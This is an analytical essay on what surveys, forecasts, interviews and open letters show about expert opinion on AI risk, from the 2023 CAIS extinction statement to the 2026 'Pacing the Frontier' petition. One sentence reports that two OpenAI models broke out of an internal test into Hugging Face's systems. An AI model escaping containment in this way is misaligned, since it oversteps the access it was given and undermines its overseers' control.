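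The groups also differed in what evidence would change their minds. The concerned participants' strongest cruxes tended to involve alignment research, while the sceptics' involved lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power harmfully. A breakthrough in alignment could therefore change the estimates of people who are already worried but barely affect those of sceptics.

Track records don't settle who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well. Both groups were years off on when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters expected it in 2035 and experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Nobody knows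 how well accuracy over three years predicts accuracy about 2100.

### Company researchers and academics

In August and September 2025, Field and two colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about what would happen if AI could automate AI research. Nine were academics, seven worked at frontier companies and four had left such companies. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

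Interviewees who worried about automating research had several reasons. Many thought it would make every other danger from AI arrive sooner, or that laws and institutions couldn't keep up. Six worried that whoever automated research first would gain lasting power, and six worried that people like themselves would lose their jobs or become irrelevant. A closed survey question would have put all of these people in one category.

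Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company staff said this was because they had seen first-hand how quickly earlier objections failed. Some academics described a culture in which researchers could be dismissed as cranks for talking about an "intelligence explosion", meaning AI that improves itself faster and faster. Interviewees also pointed out that academics who expect automated AI research tend to leave for the companies, and that companies have investors to impress. Each of these could explain the difference, but the interviews don't establish how much each one matters.

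The interviewers chose people for their prominence and for the variety of their views, so "20 of 25" does not mean that 80% of AI researchers agree. The interviewees also knew the topic in advance and had discussed it at length before comparing it with other risks, which probably made the topic seem more important.

Interviews are much better for finding researchers' reasons than for measuring how common each reason is. If 10% of researchers hold some view, 25 randomly chosen interviewees would include at least one of them 93% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁵). If 2% hold it, the chance is about 40%. Seeking out dissenters improves those odds but makes the totals even less representative. The interviewers also asked what evidence would change people's minds, and the answers included an AI that writes 10,000 lines of correct code or completes a 40-hour task by itself. Interviewing the same people again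 as AI passes such milestones would show whether they do change their minds.

### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly through the panel that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In the summer of 2025, panellists forecast how much AI will affect society by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. They answered again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point. Surveying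 different people each time would have shown the small rise in the average but not that individuals had moved in opposite directions.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The estimates covered two of the panel's scenarios for 2030: slow progress, which leaves AI a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for experts:

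| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Part of the fivefold difference by 2100 may come from other features of a world with rapid progress, such as weaker regulation, rather than from speed itself.

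Panellists also disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Those who gave higher shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. Two panellists who expect the same war could therefore report different levels of AI risk. Definitions vary even more between studies. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, which surveyed 272 experts, counts losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, while the institute uses the same threshold for a lesser "harm event", which its median expert thinks is 62% likely by 2050.

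Conditional questions can reveal differences that a single probability hides. Suppose two forecasters both put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 4%. One thinks the risk is 10% if progress is rapid and 2% otherwise, and gives rapid progress a 25% chance. The other thinks the speed of progress makes no difference. If progress is rapid, the first forecaster's estimate will rise to 10% and the second's will stay at 4%, but their answers to a question about overall risk would have been identical.

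## The 2023 statement on extinction risk

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the best-known joint statement on AI risk on 30 May 2023. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and it places that risk alongside others that threaten whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to avoid disagreements over the reasons for concern, so they cut the text to one sentence that people could sign for different reasons.

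### How the sentence came about

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, came up with the idea for the statement. He proposed a single sentence instead of a long letter because it could attract broader agreement. That April, in *Facing AI extinction*, Krueger (2023) had described the White House press secretary laughing at a question about AI killing everyone on Earth and asked why more experts weren't speaking up. He later told Canadian MPs that AI researchers had long treated extinction as a taboo subject and feared for their careers if they raised it.

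Dan Hendrycks, the head of CAIS, gave several reasons for keeping the text to 22 words. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that he wanted to unite experts who share a general concern but disagree about particular risks or remedies, and thought a list of 30 proposals would dilute the message. He also worried that people would object to small details in a longer text, according to *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023).

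CAIS first showed the sentence to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak more freely about AI's dangers. The sentence then reached several major AI companies, where some employees signed it.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that the organisers checked each signature by email or personal contact. People who signed later had to give a work email address, a job title and an affiliation, and then answer a verification email. The organisers published only the names they considered notable enough, because they thought this would give the statement more authority. The list therefore leaves out an unknown number of people who agreed with the statement and tried to sign it.

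### Who signed and who didn't

More than 350 people had signed the statement by the day of publication. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, more than 100 professors of AI, and the people who wrote the standard AI textbook. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, headed the list. Specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons also signed, as did a former president of Estonia and the singer Grimes.

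The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) divides the signatories into "AI scientists" and "other notable figures", which doesn't show how many work for AI companies. Their job titles are more informative. The first 266 names on the list CAIS displayed in October 2024 break down roughly as follows.

| Signatories | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 144 | 54% |
| Staff and executives of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | 47 | 18% |
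| Others, including other companies, charities, former officials and celebrities | 75 | 28% |

Only a little over half of the academics who signed are labeled "AI scientist". The rest include philosophers, doctors, lawyers and physicists, whose signatures show concern outside the field but are little evidence of what AI researchers think. Some well-known alignment researchers signed, such as Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, but they are a small minority of the signatories.

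The most prominent researcher who did not sign was Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. No leader of Meta signed, although two of its employees appear on the 2024 list. The Decoder's *Existential risk* notes that Gary Marcus was also missing at launch, shortly after he testified to the US Senate in favour of more AI regulation. A week later, Andrew Ng, another leading machine learning researcher, wrote in *Existential Risk?* (2023) that he respected many of the signatories but couldn't see what they were worried about.

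Elon Musk didn't sign either, despite having warned about AI for years. People may not have signed because they rejected the statement, supported it but disliked the wording, or never received an invitation. LeCun and Ng made their views public, but only the organisers could know why most of the others didn't sign.

### What the words commit a signatory to

DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) points out that the statement does not specify the dangers, their severity, the remedy or who should be responsible for it. The statement also gives no probability or date and, read literally, commits its signatories to little.

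| Phrase | What a signatory accepts | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "Mitigating" | Something can reduce the risk | Whether that is research, regulation, a pause or a careful company getting there first |
| "the risk of extinction from AI" | The risk is above zero | Its size, its timing, and whether it comes from misaligned AI or from people misusing AI |
| "should be a global priority" | The problem deserves attention in more than one country | Who should act, and at what cost |
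| "alongside other societal-scale risks" | AI belongs on a list of major dangers | Whether it is more or less likely than the others to cause a disaster |

The last phrase ranks AI by how much attention it deserves, not by how likely it is to cause a disaster. Someone could put the chance of nuclear war this century at 10% and the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1%, and still want governments to treat both as priorities. With eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction is equivalent to eight million deaths on average.

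One signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, did not hold even the view in the second row of the table. Two days after the statement was published, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that AI does not pose a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as a comparison that put AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, deserving similar effort. He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and resolved to stop signing group statements. The misreading is understandable, because few people expect a pandemic or a nuclear war to kill everyone, so putting AI beside them makes it easier to take "extinction" loosely.

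People with all of the following views could therefore sign without contradicting themselves, except for the last, whose signature depends on Schneier's reading:

- Extinction is 50% likely within 20 years, and governments should ban work on superintelligence now.
- Extinction is 1% likely, and the safest course is for my company to build superintelligence before a careless rival does.
- AI will always do what people tell it, but terrorists will use it to design a plague.
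- Alignment is nearly solved, and governments should make companies use the solution.
- Nobody will ever solve alignment.
- AI won't cause extinction, but it could do as much damage as a pandemic.

The fourth and fifth of these are opposite views of the technical problem, so the number of signatures doesn't show how hard alignment is, and the statement doesn't mention alignment. When CBS MoneyWatch asked for details, Hendrycks sent a list of ways AI could harm society. According to Bova, in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, the list included using AI to create bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics, which is a danger even if the AI does exactly what its user wants.

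The reasons signatories gave in public were similarly mixed. In an NPR interview (Michigan Public, 2023), Scott Niekum, who runs a lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, talked about dangers ranging from near-term effects on minority groups to later catastrophe. The environmentalist Bill McKibben told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, and hoped that people might deal with one of these problems in time.

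### What a longer text would have cost

If people sign only texts they fully accept, every added claim can lose signatories and none can gain any. The share of people who accept both claim A and claim B can't be larger than the share who accept either one:

share accepting A and B ≤ the smaller of (share accepting A, share accepting B)

A statement can lose support by adding demands. In the AI Impacts survey of October 2023, 70% of researchers wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority, and 35% preferred slower AI progress. A statement calling only for higher priority could have won support from up to 70% of them. If it had also called for slower progress, it could have won at most 35%, and less if some who preferred slower progress did not want safety research given higher priority.

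Changing a single word can have a similar effect. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) makes a much stronger claim than the 2023 sentence, in which reducing extinction risk is one priority among several. McKibben, whose main cause is the climate, might well have refused to sign a text with "overriding" in it. The July 2026 letter from AI company employees makes the same trade between strength and signatures by deliberately not spelling out the dangers in full, as Zvi observes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

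### The pause letter

Two months before the CAIS statement, another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, published a much more specific open letter. Dated 22 March 2023, it called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Signatories included Musk, Bengio and Stuart Russell, but few people from the leading AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

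Altman signed the CAIS statement, which lacked nuance and did not call for a pause. This fits the idea that the March letter's demand for a pause had reduced its support, particularly among people who would have had to carry out the pause. But other things had also changed since March. Hinton, for example, still worked at Google then and avoided criticising companies while he was employed there.

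The pause letter nevertheless collected far more signatures, because it was open to the public. Estimates of the total range from over 30,000 to over 50,000. Some of the early signatures were fake, and an early commenter on the forum post *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments* wrote that the letter's sign-up process couldn't keep out fake names. The CAIS list is shorter partly because its organisers screened it, so comparing the totals doesn't show which text had wider support.

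Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, asked signatories of the pause letter why they had signed it. They wrote to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly all the early ones from MIT. Of the 143 people they contacted, 37 contributed, and 21 of those gave interviews, mostly in April and May 2023. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that almost none of them had signed with much hope of a pause, and that most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe.

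Some signatories disagreed with much of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but expected the letter to have an impact because of who else was signing. One anonymous signatory hadn't read all of it.

People signed the letter because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted to draw attention to it. The roboticist Alan Winfield hoped to reach regulators. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter would give companies a justification for being cautious. Signatories' worries included misinformation, job losses, emotional attachment to chatbots and military use. A few feared extinction, including the software researcher James Koppel, who thought even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not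 to build more powerful systems.

Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university course and admit that their sample is small and biased. The 26% who replied may have had more unusual or interesting reasons for signing than the rest. The paper can't show what proportion of all signatories disagreed with the letter, but a few clear cases show that a signature doesn't prove agreement with the text.

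This also weakens the simple account of the trade-off, which assumed that people sign only what they fully accept. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, described weighing up the letter and signing because its sentiment matched Rosman's views on average. A long text can therefore attract signatures from people who reject parts of it. Each claim that organisers add either reduces the number of signatures or makes them weaker evidence that signers agree with the whole text.

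At least two of the interviewees later signed the CAIS statement, so the interviews also give some indication of what worried its signatories. Phillip Isola, a computer vision researcher at MIT, worried most that countries would turn AI into weapons. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, talked about propaganda and about systems that optimise the wrong objective. Of these concerns, only the last is about alignment.

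### A measurement and a public signal

The CAIS statement shows that several hundred named people would publicly endorse a minimal claim. It added little to what was known about how common the concern was, because the AI Impacts survey of summer 2022 had already found that 48% of responding researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* named its signatories, and its organisers had aims besides measuring opinion. According to its short preamble, people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The organisers wanted the one-sentence statement to make this easier and to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts share the concern.

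Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose ten researchers in a department privately worry about extinction, and each believes the other nine would laugh. They could learn from an anonymous poll that several colleagues agree, but a researcher who read it might still keep quiet, unsure whether the others had seen it or would admit to their answers. If Hinton and Bengio sign a public statement that makes headlines, each of the ten knows about it and knows that the others do too. Raising the subject then becomes much less risky, even if nobody's estimate of the danger has changed.

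Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private, and that even people in AI wrongly believed there were just a handful of "doomers". The physicist Max Tegmark, chief organiser of the pause letter, says in an interview in AIPressRoom's *Six months on from the “pause” letter* that the letter's key goal was similarly to let worried researchers and executives speak without fear of ridicule.

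There is some evidence that the CAIS statement worked as a signal. When a reporter asked about it, the press secretary whose laughter Krueger had described answered seriously that the country had to mitigate AI's risks to seize its opportunities. Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, wrote that the government was looking at the matter "very carefully". But politicians were already paying more attention to AI that spring, and Altman had testified to the Senate two weeks earlier, so nobody can say how much the statement contributed.

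Judging by the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and October 2023, researchers' private estimates of the risk hardly changed. This suggests that the statement did more to reveal existing concern than to create new concern, as its organisers had intended.

Public signatures can make the statement a more effective signal but a worse measure of opinion. The organisers approached famous researchers first, and their names presumably made it easier for others to sign. Someone who signs because Hinton did is not giving an independent judgement of the risk. A survey avoids this by keeping answers private, but it then can't show a nervous researcher which colleagues agree.

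### Capture, distraction and marketing

Many critics suspected the executives' motives. In *regulatory capture*, an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, for example by supporting licences that established companies can afford but newcomers can't. Altman had supported government licences for the makers of the most advanced models. He had also threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's planned AI rules before backing down, DW reports. Hendrycks, the head of CAIS, later gained an industry connection too when Musk's new AI company, xAI, made him its safety adviser, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*. Two of xAI's co-founders signed the statement.

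Defenders of the statement reply that most signatories are academics, who have little to gain from a licensing scheme. The 2024 list supports this: 219 of the first 266 signatories were not staff of Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, and about two-thirds of those 219 were academics. A few professors also work for AI companies, and others may benefit if alarm about AI brings attention and funding to their field, but it would be hard to explain the whole list this way.

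The reply shows that the statement would still have wide support without the executives, but it doesn't clear them. The capture argument is a good reason to give their signatures less weight as evidence. It doesn't show that the risk is small, because the executives could profit from the statement even if it is true.

Critics also objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. The computational linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about the real harms companies do in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan replied to the statement by arguing that most signatories probably think runaway AI is still some way off. If so, more urgent dangers such as inequality and the abuse of AI by governments and companies deserve more weight. Schneier quotes and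 endorses their reply.

Hendrycks answered that societies can manage several risks at once, and CAIS said in its press release that addressing the harms people already suffer was crucial. This answer somewhat understates the problem, because attention is limited. But the critics also need evidence that concern about extinction displaces other concerns, and there was little sign of that among researchers a year later. In the UCL survey of summer 2024, researchers still named misuse and misinformation as top worries far more often than existential risk. The same may not be true of politicians, who have less time for each subject.

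Some critics also regard the statement as a kind of advertising. Popular Science expressed this suspicion in the headline *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, and Meyer argued that the sentence exaggerates the power of the companies' technology without limiting what they can do. This theory fits Hinton poorly, because he left Google before signing. It is harder to rule out for the executives, because signing required almost nothing of them. Under the pause letter, they would have given up six months of work on their most advanced models, and few people from their companies signed it. One would expect that if the warnings were marketing, but also if people at these companies sincerely feared extinction and thought a six-month pause would do nothing to prevent it.

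## Statements of 2025 and 2026, and who signs them

Signing the 2023 sentence committed people to almost nothing, but two later statements called for more. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies released *Pacing the Frontier*, which calls for tools to slow AI development but not for a slowdown yet.

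| Statement | What it asks for | Who could sign | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months in training the most powerful models | Anyone | Over 30,000 |
| CAIS statement, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing extinction risk | People the organisers considered notable | Over 350 on the first day |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition, with two conditions for lifting it | Anyone | 71,390 by July 2026 |
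| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US support for building the means to slow AI | Staff of frontier AI companies | 1,386 by 19 September 2026 |

### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until there is both strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether either condition is met.

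Someone who wants their own company to build superintelligence before a careless rival does could sign the 2023 sentence, but not this one. Signatories still don't have to believe that extinction is likely, because the preamble lists concerns ranging from people becoming economically obsolete to the end of humanity. The preamble defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The launch announcement, which the institute's site now dates to March 2026, uses "most" instead, so people who read only the announcement may have had a less advanced system in mind.

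AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 scientists, political figures and celebrities at the launch on 22 October. By the end of the month the total was almost 65,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The next 6,000 or so signatures took about nine months, which suggests that the total mostly reflects a burst of publicity. The total of 71,390 includes 5,000 signatures from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

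These figures don't show how many signatories were AI researchers, because the institute publishes no breakdown by profession. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed, and The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names two prominent Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin. The institute also mentions researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, without saying how many. AI safety specialists must be a tiny minority, because even if all of the roughly 1,100 people who worked full-time in the field in 2025 had signed, they would make up less than 2% of the names.

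The best-known signatories are a much more varied group than in 2023, when academics made up over half of the first 266 names on the CAIS list. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, from opposite ends of American politics, as well as evangelical leaders, a papal adviser, a retired head of the US armed forces, and Prince Harry. Most leaders of the AI companies did not sign. Futurism's *Steves Unite* notes the absence of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had both signed the 2023 CAIS statement. Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, was also missing. The stronger demand lost the organisers some signatures, mostly from people whose business plans it would forbid.

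Even this stronger text allowed different readings. Russell called it only a requirement for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Bengio described what scientists must work out to advance safely towards superintelligence. The actor Stephen Fry saw no need to pursue superintelligence at all, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called building it immoral and completely unnecessary. For Bengio, the two conditions describe a route to superintelligence, while Fry and Moore would presumably still object if someone met both conditions.

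Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summed up the launch by saying that "experts want to ban it", but the list shows only that some experts do.

Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* sets out the most discussed objection, made by the AI policy writer Dean Ball, and the replies to it. Ball argued that enforcing such a prohibition would require a global body with dangerous amounts of power, and that people were signing a pleasant sentence whose practical version "would not feel nice to sign". Tegmark replied that campaigners against child labour had been right to demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The blogger Scott Alexander similarly argued that a vague statement can establish that people care about a problem, and that detailed plans can come later.

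Ball also said he would have stayed silent if the text had said "never". He objected to the condition about safety because he didn't see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed that the drafters added the condition to win over people like Ball. So a qualification that makes a demand milder doesn't always gain signatures.

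### The option to slow down

Ball did sign *Pacing the Frontier* nine months later. By then he worked for OpenAI, so he may have signed because of the different text, his new job or the events in between.

*Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. No company or country wants to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't ask anyone to use those tools yet.

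The statement appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test and into Hugging Face's systems. It had 1,134 signatories that day, 1,171 in a copy from the statement's site on 29 July, and 1,386 by 19 September. Huxiu's Chinese-language report *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) says that the organisers verified signatories' identities.

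Many more alignment researchers signed this statement than can easily be found on the 2023 list. The signatories include people who lead safety or alignment work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. But the text contains no claim about how hard alignment is, and the signatories who mention the subject differ. Zachary Kenton, who leads an AI oversight team at Google, calls oversight a tractable problem that needs more research and time. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, writes that nobody yet knows how to keep smarter-than-human systems under control and that building them is "insane and suicidal".

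Signatories could add a public comment, and 70 had done so in the copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on launch day. Some of them clearly want a slowdown soon:

- Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had also signed the 2025 statement, describes a "deadly race" and says that people must coordinate to slow it down in order to survive.
- David Clyde, who works on training OpenAI's models, is afraid of every path that doesn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future.
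- Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, sees "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down".

Others want only the option:

- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet.
- Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, calls deliberate pacing "potentially extreme" and says that it may never be necessary.
- Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but would rather see a planned attempt than one improvised in a crisis.
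- Dylan Moore of OpenAI supports the goal but wants the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advance.

A few comments fit neither group. Grace Atwood of Anthropic says slowing down means moving more research into safety, not doing research more slowly. Lauren Deason of Meta signed but noted that the ability to "pace" AI needs a much clearer definition. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI calls his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he worries about regulatory capture and also distrusts governments with powerful technology.

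About 6% of the signatories commented, and those with strong feelings were probably more likely to, so we can't estimate from the comments how many signatories want a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). He may be right about most of them, but Clyde and Gao are exceptions, or close to it.

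ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, reported that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI development. Clyde holds that view, but Hadfield and Song signed something different, and some readers would never have learned of the distinction.

### Praise, vagueness and the response from China

Supporters were most impressed that rivals had agreed at all. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the list showed a "strong consensus". The Decoder observed that the signatories don't agree with each other. Both descriptions are fair, because the signatories agree on a request but disagree about why it matters and what should follow.

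Nolan called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". Nate Soares of MIRI, whose clause-by-clause critique Zvi reproduces, was harsher. He suspected that "address emerging risks" lets the public think of models escaping from tests while the signatories think of AI wiping out humanity. He also called "pace" a weasel word and wanted the text to mention an option to stop. Zvi accepts that the ambiguity is deliberate and defends it, because the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. This seems sound as a political judgement, but it confirms, for anyone using the list to measure opinion, that the drafters chose words to hide disagreements.

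Suspicion about motives also returned. Huxiu reports that some academics and practitioners saw the petition as an attempt by leading companies to change the rules after losing ground. On the day the petition appeared, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that preaching AI doom and centralising control was more dangerous, although Meta's chief scientist had signed it.

The July petition calls for an international effort, so China's view matters. Beijing's best-documented response is to stronger calls made in September. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay that argued for slowing the industry down and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* (2026) reports that Beijing dismissed the September calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". President Trump also rejected a slowdown, because he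 wanted to keep the American lead over China. Neither response shows what the two governments think of the petition's milder request, and Beijing's response doesn't show what Chinese researchers think. The petition's signatures don't show that either, because 98% of the first signatories worked for four American companies.

### A numerator without a denominator

A list of signatories shows how many people signed a statement. Calculating the share who signed also requires the number of people who had the chance to sign, which nobody outside the organisers knows for the 2023 and 2025 statements.

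As in 2023, people may not have signed because they disagreed, were cautious, feared their employer's reaction or never saw the text. Some may have wanted it to go further. Someone who thinks AI development should stop today, for example, could reasonably refuse to sign a request for tools. Counting all non-signers as opponents would therefore be as wrong as ignoring them.

*Pacing the Frontier* is a partial exception because only employees of frontier companies could sign, so the number of signatures can be compared with the companies' headcounts. Zvi relays a calculation by the AI researcher Andrew Trask that 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, based on the number of people listing each employer on LinkedIn. The result depends heavily on the headcount used. The table below combines akrolsmir's launch-day counts with the LinkedIn figures and other headcounts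 reported for 2026.

| Company | Signatories | Headcount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 (LinkedIn, July) | 9.6% |
| Anthropic | 533 | about 5,300 (company filing, end of September) | 10.1% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 (LinkedIn, July) | 3.2% |
| OpenAI | 330 | about 8,000 (planned for the end of the year) | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | 330 | about 4,500 (Financial Times, March) | 7.3% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 (LinkedIn, July) | 1.9% |

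The two figures for Anthropic agree well. OpenAI's LinkedIn figure is more than twice the number of employees reported in March, and it probably includes former staff and contractors who still list the company. The true share at OpenAI is more likely between 4% and 7%. The Google row is the least reliable, because the headcount seems to cover only Google DeepMind, while the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business.

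If everyone who signed agrees with the text, then at least 10% of Anthropic's staff agree with it. The true figure could be anywhere from there to 100%, because

share who signed = share who agree × chance that someone who agrees signs

Signatures from 10% of a company's staff could mean that 20% agreed and half of those signed, or that 80% agreed and one in eight of those signed. For the same reason, Anthropic's higher share of signatories doesn't prove that its staff are more worried than OpenAI's. If 60% agreed at both companies, then about 17% of those who agreed signed at Anthropic, compared with perhaps 7–12% at OpenAI. Anthropic staff may have shared the link with each other more.

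Even the minimum of 10% assumes that nobody signs a text they reject, and some people signed the pause letter despite rejecting its text. The figure is also a minimum for agreement with the request, which is different from wanting AI development to slow down. It covers all staff, including recruiters and salespeople, some of whom signed, so the share among researchers could be much higher or lower.

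Employers can distort a list of signatories by making staff afraid to sign or by making it easy to sign. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 (24%) withheld their names from the public list, which is consistent with the common worry that staff stay silent to protect their jobs. But signing may have been the comfortable choice at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The 62 signatures from Meta look like better evidence of independent opinion, although some of those staff may have signed before they saw Zuckerberg's criticism, which came out the same day.

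Senior people also seem to be overrepresented. Zvi observes that far more than 4% of the biggest names signed, and suspects the organisers focused on them.

A staff letter can occasionally avoid the denominator problem. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter pressing the board to bring back Altman, whom it had just dismissed. Because about 90% of employees signed, the views of the rest hardly matter. But colleagues could see who hadn't signed, which gave people a strong reason to sign.

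A small anonymous poll would be more informative about support for *Pacing the Frontier* than another thousand signatures. The share of Anthropic employees who agree with the statement is currently known only to within a 90-point range. If a pollster showed the text to 200 randomly chosen employees and all of them answered "agree", "disagree" or "unsure", the margin of error would be about seven percentage points.

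### Warnings from individuals in September 2026

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after about four months there and roughly three years in AI research. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and claimed that AI developers sincerely believe their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. According to Bloomberg, his post received more than 150 million views.

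Other researchers backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed that staff there believe AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who formerly led safety work at the US government's AI standards centre, now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

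These statements are hard to combine because each describes something different. Coxon's "could" is compatible with a chance of 1% or 50%. Hubinger gave a probability that all humans will die by a given date. Christiano wrote about loss of control, which people might survive, and didn't give a probability.

Fortune (2026) called Hubinger's figure close to that of the 2022 AI Impacts survey, in which the median researcher gave a 10% chance to humans losing control of AI with results as bad as extinction. The numbers are close, but the survey question had no time limit and included permanent disempowerment, while Hubinger's estimate covers only extinction within ten years. Someone who accepts Hubinger's figure would probably give a considerably higher one for the survey question.

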